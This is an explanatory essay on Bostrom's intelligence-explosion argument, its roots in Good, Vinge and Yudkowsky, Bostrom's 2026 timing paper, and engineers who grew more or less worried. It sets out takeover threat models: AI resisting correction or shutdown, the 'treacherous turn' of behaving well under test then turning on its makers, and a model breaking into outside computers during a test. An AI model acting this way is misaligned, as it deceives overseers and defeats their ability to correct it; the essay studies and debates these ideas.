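# Bostrom's intelligence explosion argument and the engineers who came to doubt it

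## Bostrom's argument and where it came from

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence, driven by machines that design better machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), which he wrote as director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He argued that such an explosion could put a single system beyond human control, with goals its makers never intended, and could plausibly end humanity. People who build software and machine-learning systems have disagreed about the argument ever since. Some took it seriously at first and later rejected it, while others came to take it seriously after doubting it.

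The book defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", a definition Fitch put to Bostrom in an interview in *Letter from Utopia*. A chess program does not qualify, however strong, because it beats people in only one domain. Recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI, which is then better at building the next. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries.

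"Singularity" is an older and looser word for a point after which technological change outruns human understanding or control. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk agreed, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke only of its "foothills". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, disagreed: "No, and nor does Altman". TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026), which collected these remarks, noted that the speakers don't share a definition. An intelligence explosion is one way a singularity could come about, but someone can also claim a singularity just because progress is fast. Bostrom's argument needs the stronger claim that machines are improving machines.

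### From Good to Bostrom

Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* traces the singularity to the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s, but the idea of an intelligence explosion came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes alongside Alan Turing during the war. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and each of those could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the machine that set it off would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

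Bostrom adopted that inference and its name, and the "last invention" line appears again in his interview for the Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2016). He was less certain than Good, who wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Bostrom argued that its speed would depend on how hard each further improvement is to find. Good mentioned control only in a proviso at the end of a sentence, but most of Bostrom's book is about it.

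Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the term "singularity" in a 1993 essay. He predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. In a passage quoted by Live Science, he wrote that the runaway would "probably occur faster than any technical revolution seen so far". He thought its trigger might surprise even the researchers involved. Vinge also listed several routes to superhuman intelligence, including computers, networks, links between brains and machines, and biological enhancement of people. Bostrom surveys similar routes. But Vinge thought humans could not forecast what would happen after the singularity, whereas Bostrom spends several chapters forecasting what a superintelligence would do.

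In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil put dates on the idea, extrapolating exponential trends in computing to predict human-level AI in 2029 and a singularity in 2045, with people merging with their machines. He remains one of the idea's public faces, and Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) included him among the six people whose views on the singularity it gathered in November. Bostrom draws on Kurzweil least. He drops the word "singularity" early in the book, saying that people have used it in too many senses and that it has acquired utopian associations. He also gives no firm date. He reports surveys in which the median respondent put a 50% chance on human-level machine intelligence by 2040, but thinks such answers give too little probability to a late arrival.

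Much of what is distinctive in Bostrom's version came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. From about 2000 Yudkowsky wrote about "seed AI", a modest system that is mainly good at improving itself, and argued that it would not be friendly to people unless somebody worked out how to make it so. He also argued that the gap between a dull person and Einstein, though it looks wide to people, is small on a scale that includes mice and superintelligences, so a machine could cross it quickly. Bostrom uses this argument when he discusses the speed of takeoff. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which the two men wrote together, has a section on keeping AI safe as it approaches human intelligence. Bostrom never adopted Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster, and by 2026 he was arguing against it in print.

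### The argument in steps

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a seminar handout from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reconstructs Bostrom's argument from his chapters, since he does not present it as a numbered proof. The version below follows the same order in smaller steps, each stated as strongly as Bostrom states it.

1. Human-level machine intelligence is possible. Evolution produced human minds without foresight, and engineers have several routes to try, so that the failure of one would not close the others. Bostrom has little doubt about this and a great deal of doubt about when it will happen.

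2. Such a machine could improve itself. Research on AI is intellectual work, and a machine that matches people at intellectual work can do it. Gains in ability then feed back into the search for further gains. Bostrom treats the feedback as real and its strength as an open question.

3. The takeoff might be fast. Bostrom expresses its speed as the design effort applied to a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. He thinks it likely that a takeoff, if one happens at all, will be explosive. Minutes or days are a possibility that he takes seriously without predicting it.

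4. The leading project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. Bostrom calls this possible, and more probable the faster the takeoff.

5. The machine's goals need not be ours. This is the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. It is a claim about what can exist, and it gives no odds.

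6. Most goals would make the machine seek resources and resist correction. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. A system cannot reach its goal, whatever the goal is, if somebody switches it off or rewrites the goal first. He considers this likely of a sufficiently capable agent.

7. Good behaviour under test is weak evidence. A system that is still weak has reason to behave well whether or not its goals are safe, and it may turn on its makers once it is strong. Bostrom names this the treacherous turn and presents it as a way for things to fail, with no estimate of how often.

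8. Existential catastrophe is therefore a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion. "Default" here means what happens if nobody solves the problem of control in time.

The Karlsruhe handout equates existential catastrophe with the extinction of human civilization. Bostrom's definition also includes a future where people survive but permanently lose most of what they could have become. The handout also states as a premise, without qualification, that an early superintelligence has the means to take control of every resource on Earth. Bostrom is more cautious in his eighth-chapter summary, where he writes that the first superintelligence "may" shape the future, "could easily" have goals quite unlike human ones, and "would likely" have reasons to acquire resources without limit. His preface warns that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong" and asks readers to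 take each "possibly" and "probably" as deliberate. Bostrom does not claim that catastrophe is certain, so refuting that claim does not refute his argument. But a conclusion that requires several uncertain claims to be true together is less likely than any one of them, and Bostrom never estimates their combined probability.

The conclusion also depends on some steps more than others, so rejecting one step does not always defeat it. If the takeoff were slow, one project would find it much harder to pull away from the rest, but large numbers of machines with the wrong goals would still be dangerous. If the orthogonality thesis were false, and high intelligence brought good values with it, a fast takeoff might be welcome.

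The rest of the book is about what to do. Bostrom describes two kinds of control: limiting what a system can do, and shaping its goals. He trusts limits only for a while, because a superintelligence would probably get around them in ways its builders had not thought of. Safety then depends mainly on giving the machine the right values before it becomes powerful. He also proposes differential technological development, a policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them.

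### What it means to train a model

Bostrom wrote before large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, and several later doubts about his argument concern how developers make them. AI researchers long disagreed about the right method. In *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, Mounk describes one camp that wanted to work out the rules of thought and write them into a machine, and another that expected intelligence to emerge from artificial neural networks. The second camp won, and Wright, Mounk's guest, points out that this meant losing a benefit of old-fashioned programs, which a person can read through and understand.

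A neural network has no such text. It consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed series of arithmetic operations that combine the weights with an input to produce an output. For a language model, the input is writing, and the output is a probability for each word or part of a word that might come next. Before training, the weights are random, so the predictions are worthless.

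Suppose the training text contains "the opposite of hot is cold", and the model, shown the first five words, gives "cold" a probability of 0.6. The training software scores the error as the negative logarithm of that probability, about 0.51. Had the model given "cold" 0.9, the error would have been about 0.11. For each weight, the software then works out whether a slightly larger or a slightly smaller value would have reduced the error, and by how much, and it moves the weight a small distance in that direction:

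new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error)

The software repeats this over trillions of words. Weights that encode some grammar and some chemistry predict the text better, so the process arrives at them without anyone programming in either subject.

A later stage uses rewards instead of examples. The model writes whole answers, which are scored by human raters, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. The software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. When the developers are satisfied, they freeze the weights and release the model.

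A trained model's goal is not written anywhere in it. Developers choose the examples and the rewards, and the model's tendencies are a by-product of the weights that happened to score well. Wright likens training to evolution as much as to learning. His comparison can worry a reader, since evolution gave people desires that no one designed, or reassure one, since nothing in training obviously installs a single fixed ambition of the kind Bostrom assumes in his examples.

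The other feature is that a model's weights are frozen after training. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, whom the Israeli news site Srugim quotes in *מאסק ואלטמן* ("Musk and Altman"), stress that existing models do not learn as they run. A model that broke into outside computers during a test, they write, was exactly the same model afterwards. A model can use notes and documents it is given, which provides a kind of memory, but this does not change its weights. Early writing about seed AI pictured a program that makes itself more intelligent by editing its own source code. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* reports that leading models can already write and refine their own software. But self-improvement now mostly means that a model helps to build its successor, by writing training code or running experiments, and the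 successor still needs its own training run and the computing power for it.

### How the book spread

*Superintelligence* is a dense book, and The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) called it a "curious" work to find on the Times best-seller list. Musk tweeted that Bostrom was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes." At around the same time, Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Bill Gates and Altman were also admirers, according to Al-Sibai's *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (2025). Altman co-founded OpenAI with Musk and others the year after the book came out.

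Many more people learned of the argument second-hand. In January 2015 the blogger Tim Urban published *The AI Revolution*, a two-part essay with a stated reading time of nearly two hours, on his site Wait But Why. He wrote that three weeks of research had convinced him that this was "by far THE most important topic for our future", and he opened the second part with a quotation from Bostrom (Urban, 2015). Newspapers shortened the case further. Miles reported Bostrom's hopes for an end to disease and hunger, but the headline, *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, mentioned only the danger.

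By October 2016 the argument was familiar enough among programmers that one of them, Maciej Cegłowski, gave a talk against it at a web developers' conference in Zagreb. The published text, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), first lays out the premises the argument needs and names the investors and billionaires who found them persuasive. By then the popular versions had lost most of Bostrom's qualifiers, so it is not always clear whether an engineer who stopped accepting "Bostrom's argument" had rejected the version in his book or one from a blog post.

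### Bostrom's position in 2026

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, and Bostrom now works independently. Al-Sibai reports that he told the *London Standard* in 2025, "It's all happening now," and judged the world to be on track towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people in all areas. He was more measured in August 2026, when Business Insider asked him about claims that the singularity had arrived. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* gives his answer. He compared the moment to crossing the edge of a black hole, where a traveller passes the point of no return without noticing. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current AI, but said it lacks continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job as a person does. Working with today's systems, he said, is like having a brilliant and highly educated recruit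 for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

Users encounter that limitation because the model's weights are frozen. Bostrom and the Sydney researchers, Riemer and Peter, largely agree on these facts but interpret them differently. Riemer and Peter deny that humans and machines can be placed on a single scale of intelligence, whereas Bostrom treats continual learning as a missing capability that somebody may develop.

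Bostrom counts some of what has happened since 2014 as good news. In an interview with the Swiss site Watson, published in French as *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d'années*, he noted that near-human systems already exist, talk naturally and understand human concepts. Because they improve year by year, people find superintelligence easier to take seriously than they would have if a sudden discovery had produced it. He thinks the risk is considerable and that alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match human values, remains far from solved.

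Bostrom's larger change of view is about how much risk is worth taking. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) disagrees with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban. He replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since ageing and disease will kill everyone now alive. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison of AI development with Russian roulette.

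His simplest model is a short calculation. The average living person has about 40 years left. Suppose that a well-behaved superintelligence would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If launching the system carries a probability *x* of killing everybody at once, it lengthens the average life whenever

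(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The number made headlines, but nearly all of it comes from the 1,400. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the same calculation would put the limit at 33%. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) points out that neither the paper nor his podcast interview of 19 November offers clinical evidence that such lifespans are attainable. In the interview Bostrom called his estimate of 1,200 to 1,400 years "maybe" a "quite conservative lower bound".

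The paper's main question is when to launch. Let the risk of catastrophe start at *p*₀ and let safety research shrink it at a continuous rate *r*. Write *m*₀ for the yearly death rate today (1/40) and *m*₁ for the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The waiting time that maximizes expected years of life is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ],

or zero if the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less. Take a starting risk of 50%. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a wait of about nine years. If it removes half each year, about four years are enough. If it removes only 1% a year the formula says to launch at once, because people would die faster than the odds improved. Long delays make sense only in between, when the starting risk is high and safety work is neither very quick nor hopelessly slow.

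Bostrom then adds refinements, including discounting of the future and aversion to risk. The one that matters most in practice divides the wait into two parts, one before AGI exists and one between its creation and full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. Under many of his settings, the best course is to hurry to that point and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

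One part of the modelling fits poorly with the 2014 book. In a version with safety tests, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk, so a very dangerous system fails repeatedly. Bostrom grants that such tests would be too coarse to tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. But the book's treacherous turn was a warning that a very dangerous system might pass its tests, and the model doesn't account for such a system.

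The mathematician Olle Häggström, who has long commented on AI risk, called the position accelerationist and, in present circumstances, abhorrent. Bostrom had deliberately limited *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to the interests of people now alive. The last sentence of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* had named the reduction of existential risk as the chief moral priority, at least from an impersonal standpoint, which also counts everyone who might live later. A late chapter of that book had already noted that concern for existing people alone favours speed. In the forum version of the paper, Bostrom stresses that he left out the impersonal analysis for length and might never write it, and that anyone who wants the best timeline overall would have to take it into account.

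Bostrom's position has changed less than some of the coverage suggests. Exame's *Todos morrem mesmo* (2026) described him as the former godfather of the pessimists, now heading in the opposite direction, but also reported that he had called himself an optimist with worries to *Wired*. He had already told the Financial Times in 2016 that it would be "a tragedy if this kind of superintelligence were never developed". The 2026 paper assumes that superintelligence can be built, does its calculations for starting risks from 1% to 99%, and withdraws none of the eight steps.

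## Engineers who changed their minds, in both directions

Few engineers have publicly accepted Bostrom's argument and then publicly rejected it. Many of its critics never believed it, while others gave up a vaguer fear of clever machines or aren't engineers. It helps to distinguish these groups, because only someone who held the view and then dropped it can show how practical work affects belief in it. People have also moved the other way, and since 2023 several who know the technology well have become more worried.

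### Wozniak and Turner

Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, is the most famous person to have given up his fear of AI. He told the Australian Financial Review that "the future is scary and very bad for people", a remark quoted in ITPro's *Wozniak* and by Ubergizmo (March 2015). He said he agreed with Hawking and Musk, and he expected machines that think faster than people to get rid of the slow humans so that companies could run more efficiently. By October 2016, he was rejecting the worries of Hawking and Bostrom, according to Business Insider India's *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak dismisses AI concerns* (2016). MacDailyNews' *Woz explains why he no longer agrees with Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking* (2018) carried a CNBC report of the same change.

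Steve Wozniak described his change of mind on television in February 2023. MacDailyNews' *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes him as saying that he had once been convinced that computers would have emotions and feelings by a certain date, and then "decided to change my mind". He now thought that computers would do clever jobs for people who stayed in control, and that no machine would sit wondering "What should I do today?" He doubted that machines would have aims of their own, a doubt that does not depend on having designed computers.

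A month later Wozniak signed an open letter calling for a six-month ban on creating powerful AI tools. In interviews that May, he said he worried that "bad actors" would use AI to deceive others about who they are (Fortune, 2023). This suggests that he had not returned to his view of 2015.

Alex Turner abandoned a view closer to Bostrom's own reasoning, part of which he had helped to formalize. As a doctoral student at Oregon State University, he was first author on *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), which proved that in many simplified environments, most possible goals make it optimal to keep options open, which usually includes not being switched off. This mathematical result is similar to instrumental convergence.

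From 2022 Turner argued that people were drawing the wrong lesson from such results. The theorems describe an agent that has already found the best way to collect its reward. In training, reward only adjusts a network's weights, and the trained network need not have reward as its goal. In 2024 he published the essay *Many Arguments for AI X-Risk Are Wrong* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He based his arguments on his study of how training works, and he continued to research AI safety, later at Google DeepMind.

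### Jeff Kaufman's month of interviews

Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who blogs as jefftk, left an unusually full record of checking the argument for himself. On 3 July 2017, in *Superintelligence Risk Project*, he announced that he would spend about a month on it. Some people wanted to make AI risk a top priority, while most machine-learning researchers thought work on it was useless, at least for the time being, and he didn't think anyone really knew why they disagreed. He had already read nearly all the recommended material by word count, but only about two thirds of the individual pieces. The two figures differed mainly because *Superintelligence* is so long.

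In 2015 Jeff Kaufman wrote that mathematical work on AI safety was unlikely to be productive, as he recalled in his notes on an early interview, *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017). Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was then a research scientist at OpenAI and one of the few people who both worked on machine learning and worried about where it might lead.

Amodei divided intelligent behaviour into three parts: predicting what will happen, acting on those predictions, and having complex goals. Researchers had mostly worked on prediction and action, because the goal in a task such as winning at Go is easy to write down. He feared that AGI might arrive while specifying complicated goals was still new to everybody. His group was therefore training systems by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was better. A separate model learned to predict these judgements, so the system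 needed human judgements only when it was most uncertain.

He also thought that safety research should be worth doing as ordinary machine learning research, because working with real systems would help researchers tell whether they were making progress. Kaufman asked why companies wouldn't do such work anyway, since they want their products to behave properly. Amodei replied that the work is more useful in the long run than in the short run, so companies would do too little of it.

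Michael Littman, a computer science professor at Brown University, disagreed with nearly all of this. In *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), Kaufman recorded Littman's view that machines as smart as people would probably come eventually, but only after a great deal of conceptual work. Littman did not believe that deep neural networks and reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, could produce such machines without new ideas. He had become less impressed with deep learning since starting to work in it. When he tried to replicate published results, he often found that they depended on many settings being in just the right range, and that performance was much worse otherwise.

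Littman's main complaint was that people worried about AI risk were making deductions that were consistent with one another but that nobody had tested in the world. He thought that if nobody could tell whether such work was progress, it probably wasn't. Kaufman asked whether he meant Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Littman said its work was one example. In a later email, he also objected to treating intelligence as a physical quantity like energy. Kaufman then asked him to suppose that AGI needed only more engineering on existing techniques. Littman found this so far from his own view that he had trouble reasoning about it. He suspected that loss of control still wouldn't be among the most urgent problems, but he wasn't sure.

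Bryce Wiedenbeck, who taught AI at Swarthmore College, told Kaufman that AGI was possible and might be a serious problem, but that nobody could work on it productively yet (*Conversation with Bryce Wiedenbeck*, 2017). He had looked at the research by Amodei's group and thought it was good machine learning but very unlikely to make AGI safer, because he expected the systems that reached AGI to look very different.

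By 10 July, Kaufman had sorted the views he had encountered into three groups, which he listed in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017). He thought most machine-learning researchers considered AGI too distant to study. Many researchers working on AGI believed that it might resemble current systems, or that lessons from current systems would carry over, so they wanted to make those systems safer. MIRI and its supporters wanted to develop a theory of intelligence and decision-making first, then use it to prove that a system was safe. He traced the disagreement to whether AGI would resemble existing systems, whether theory can advance without constant testing, and whether observation alone could ever justify trusting a system.

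He also guessed that the main difference between researchers who thought the risk could be worked on now and those who did not was how far off they believed AGI to be. He reported on 18 July in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II* (2017) that this guess was wrong. He was at the start of his third week and felt he was learning less from each conversation. He had withdrawn a grant application after reaching the interview stage, and had found that he disliked this kind of solitary thinking as full-time work.

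He did not publish *Superintelligence Risk Project: Conclusion* (2017) until 15 September because he had been applying for jobs and waiting for permission to publish one more interview, which the interviewee refused. He thanked fifteen people by name and several others who had spoken anonymously. He wrote that highly qualified researchers had "massively different views" about how capable machine-learning systems were, how capable they would soon be, and how anyone could influence their development. Some people expected advanced AI to go overwhelmingly badly and others overwhelmingly well.

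Kaufman thought AGI was still "pretty far" away in both time and technical work. He was not convinced either way about whether AI risk deserved high priority. He thought some people should work on safety, and he favoured slow, steady growth of the field. He believed that finding better answers would take much deeper knowledge of machine learning than he had. He ended roughly as sceptical of untested theory as he had started, and he attributed that scepticism mostly to his experience with academic computer-science papers.

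Work on the systems of 2017 did carry over to later ones, which favours Amodei on that point. Developers now train chatbots with descendants of his group's method, and today's leading systems are deep neural networks trained partly with rewards. People still dispute whether such systems can reach AGI without the new ideas Littman thought necessary. His complaint about untested theory doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

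### Builders who never accepted it

Ben Goertzel can look like a defector because he was once Director of Research at the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, but the only research he directed there was OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. He explained this in an October 2010 essay, republished by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). The Singularity Institute and his company, Novamente, jointly provided OpenCog's first funding in 2008, and he took the title while the institute was helping to fund the project. When the Singularity Institute decided that OpenCog no longer fitted its aims, he gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser.

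The essay attacks what Goertzel called the institute's "Scary Idea": that anyone who builds advanced AGI without something close to a proof of its safety will very probably bring about the end of humanity. He had found no clear argument for this in print, so he assembled one from four claims:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be unlikely to be friendly to people.
- Human values are fragile, so a machine whose values were only roughly human would soon lose respect for them.
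- Once AGI reaches a certain level, a sudden takeoff is fairly likely.
- A sudden takeoff that starts from a system without provable safety would probably end badly for people.

Goertzel thought the claim about random minds reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. He argued that human values are probably robust, because they have changed throughout history and survived. He accepted that a sudden takeoff could happen, but only after a system had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very clever person, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe, because a proof would rest on current physics, which may change, and on a precise definition of safety, which nobody has. He suspected that any efficient general intelligence would be somewhat unpredictable by nature.

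Goertzel preferred to build simple systems, such as "artificial toddlers", study their behaviour, and develop a theory of AGI ethics from the results. People could then decide whether to continue, pause or build an AI guardian. The plan works only if early systems are safe to experiment on, which the institute's supporters denied. Goertzel also had a personal stake in the answer. He noted that anyone who fully accepted the Scary Idea should stop trying to build AGI, and commenters on his blog had told him that his own project amounted to killing everybody.

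Goertzel still agreed with Bostrom that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, and he listed Bostrom among the thinkers who did not accept the Scary Idea. His views on the speed of takeoff changed over time. Brian Tomasik, who had spent four years as a software engineer at Microsoft, collected them in Reducing Suffering (2014) for a chart comparing people's takeoff forecasts with their years of commercial software work. In 2010 Goertzel could not put odds on a sudden takeoff. In 2011 he wrote that systems of the OpenCog type very probably had the properties needed for one. By 2014 he considered an intelligence explosion probable but a five-minute one pretty unlikely. He expected AGI to take a few years to go from slightly below human level to far above it, which would be a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale.

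Eyal Dechter was more dismissive, and he wrote before Bostrom's book appeared. In January 2013 the philosopher Huw Price had argued in the New York Times that the dangers of a possible singularity deserved study. Dechter (2013), in *Is AI scary?*, replied that he was "not remotely worried" and said he had been working on an AI algorithm for many months. That work may have kept him from believing the argument, but it didn't change his mind, since he didn't believe it to begin with.

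### Towards more worry

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep neural networks. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had long thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer believed this.

Part of his reason was technical. For much of his career he had assumed that networks would improve as they became more like the brain, but he began to suspect that digital networks already had an advantage over it. People have to pass on knowledge slowly, in words, whereas many copies of a model can study different material at once and combine what they have learned, because their weights are identical and a change to one set can be added to all the others.

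Bengio signed the same open letter as Wozniak in March 2023. That July he told a United States Senate subcommittee that researchers, himself included, had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away and now believed it could come within a few years or decades. Systems such as ChatGPT had led them to revise their estimates. Both men mainly changed their view of when such AI might arrive, and the earlier date made questions about control more urgent for them, even without a takeoff of days or hours.

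Sarah Constantin, a writer with a doctorate in mathematics, changed her mind about both AI and the people who build it. In April 2023 she published "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer", but about a year later, in *Rethinking AI*, she wrote that she no longer stood by it. The earlier essay rested mostly on her doubt that existing models were on the way to acquiring whatever makes human intelligence special. She now thought it safer to assume that the industry would eventually create minds "fully intelligent in every sense that we are".

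She began to change her mind when Figure AI, a robotics company, raised $675 million. She had expected nobody to invest seriously in industrial robots that learn, because training them in simulation had a poor record, training them in the real world was expensive, and ordinary programmed robots cost less. She had also thought that researchers would ruin their careers by pursuing unusual ideas, and that the engineers doing serious work had little in common with the dreamers who talked about AGI. But Richard Sutton, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, had co-founded an AGI company. She decided she had been wrong to reason from how lazy or conventional individuals are. When there is enough money to be made by building the most powerful technology, competition favours the groups that overcome those faults.

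Investment in an idea shows that people will try it, not that it will work. Constantin claimed only that a halfway credible approach would now get an adequate test. She did not come to expect catastrophe. She still doubted that a model trained only on digital data could invent working nanotechnology without experiments, and she did not think current models had the kind of agency, or goal-seeking, that might make a machine protect itself and gather resources. She said she did not know what she thought AGI would do once it existed. She had withdrawn her objection to the early steps of Bostrom's argument and left the later ones open.

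In September 2026 the programmer Fernando Borretti described in *The Education of a Doomer* (Borretti 2026) how he had gone from excitement about AI to extreme concern. He had once hoped that alignment would be an ordinary engineering problem, solvable by experiment. Early language models encouraged him because they seemed so human, discussed morality fluently, and did little harm when they failed. Since about 2024, he wrote, developers had relied mainly on reinforcement learning to improve their models, and he thought that systems trained this way behave just as Yudkowsky had predicted. He believed that serious incidents had become more common and that capability was growing far faster than anyone's ability to control it, though he gave no figures.

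Borretti's other reason is that people may give up control of their machines. He used to assume they would want to keep it. Over several months, he noticed that AI appeared to have written blog posts, newspaper articles and even an academic paper against the use of language models. He saw programmers stop discussing compilers and logic and talk about prompts instead, and he saw people settle arguments by posting a chatbot's answer without checking it. He came to expect people to surrender control in two ways. Companies and states that hand decisions to AI may outcompete those that don't, and people may gladly hand over power because the machines would do a better job. Neither requires a sudden takeoff or a deceptive machine. The evidence is anecdotal, as Borretti half admits when he calls it a slow accumulation of tiny grains.

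### The same changes outside engineering

People who do not build software have changed their minds too, which makes it harder to attribute every such change to engineering experience. Richard Meadows, a writer, read *Superintelligence* in about 2016 and was glad that clever technical people were working on the problem. By about 2025, he writes on his site, The Deep Dish, he had largely stopped worrying, even though he thought AI was improving explosively. Much of his case comes from the physicist David Deutsch, whose ideas persuaded him that a mind able to create new explanations would also arrive at good moral ones. He also thinks that current models have no agency because their mistakes, unlike a living thing's, don't threaten their continued existence. Constantin still had a similar doubt about agency when she withdrew her essay against doom.

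Michael Wulfsohn wrote "I was convinced" in the first line of *The tyranny of the god scenario* (2018), published by the research group AI Impacts. He does not describe himself as an engineer, but says his profession had accustomed him to thinking about unlikely, serious threats. Even at the height of his belief, he would have put the chance of a sudden, all-powerful superintelligence well below 50%, yet the idea dominated his thinking. A funny video of a dog barking at its reflection reminded him how helpless people might one day be. Research on AI safety as a global public good led him to imagine other futures in detail, and they began to feel real. He admitted that he also wanted them to be more likely, partly because he thought he could do more good in them. The main change was that the sudden scenario no longer preoccupied him, though he still considered it a real possibility.

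The economics commentator Noah Smith moved in the opposite direction, writing in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that he was much more worried about AI killing everyone than he had been three years earlier. He still thought he had probably been right that the language models of early 2023 could not threaten humanity.

### The reasons they gave

| Reason | Who gave it | Effect on worry |
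|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is too far off to prepare for usefully | Littman, Wiedenbeck | Less |
| Nobody can tell whether untested theory is progress | Littman, Kaufman | Less |
| Showing that a disaster is possible doesn't make it likely | Goertzel | Less |
| Machines lack aims of their own | Wozniak, Meadows | Less |
| Trained networks differ from the ideal agents of the theory | Turner | Less |
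| Other futures came to seem as real as the sudden one | Wulfsohn | Less |
| Machines learned faster than expected | Hinton, Bengio | More |
| Money and competition will overcome practical obstacles | Constantin | More |
| Training with rewards makes models harder to control | Borretti | More |
| People hand over decisions willingly | Borretti | More |

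## Whether intelligence is one quantity that can keep rising

Bostrom's argument depends on a machine being able to have far more intelligence than any person, and on the extra intelligence having large practical effects. Some engineers doubt this more than they doubt any forecast of when an intelligence explosion would happen. If intelligence is a bundle of separate skills, or if most of it lies in tools and institutions, it is unclear what a machine would be increasing when it made itself more intelligent.

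### Three ways to exceed people

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would get through a thousand years of thinking in about nine hours. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller minds, organized so well that they far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking, in roughly the way that people are better at it than other animals. Bostrom thinks any of the three could eventually build the other two, so it matters less which comes first.

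Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, objected in 2016 that speed alone does not bring intelligence, since a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answered that nobody has run the experiment. An old processor too slow to recognize live speech could do so if it ran faster, and a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play chess decently. Until somebody can test an accurately simulated dog, he wrote, Walsh's argument is itself only speculation. Walsh's objection has less force against Bostrom's case, which involves speeding up a mind already as capable as a person's.

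Bostrom also relies on Yudkowsky's point that the gap between a dull and a brilliant person is small on the full scale of minds. From this he infers that engineers will probably take longer to reach the dull person's level than to get from there to beyond the brilliant person's. But Bostrom's scale has no units, and a short distance on a scale can still take great effort to cross.

Muehlhauser (2012) defined intelligence as how well an agent gets what it prefers across many kinds of problem, relative to the resources it uses. This definition doesn't refer to human beings, but to calculate an agent's intelligence, someone would have to decide which problems to include and how much weight to give each. The practitioners object that no such list of problems is neutral.

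### Chollet's case against a brain in a jar

François Chollet, who created the widely used neural network library Keras, was an engineer at Google when he published "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in 2017. Yudkowsky answered him almost paragraph by paragraph in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet later restated his case in *François Chollet*, an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast.

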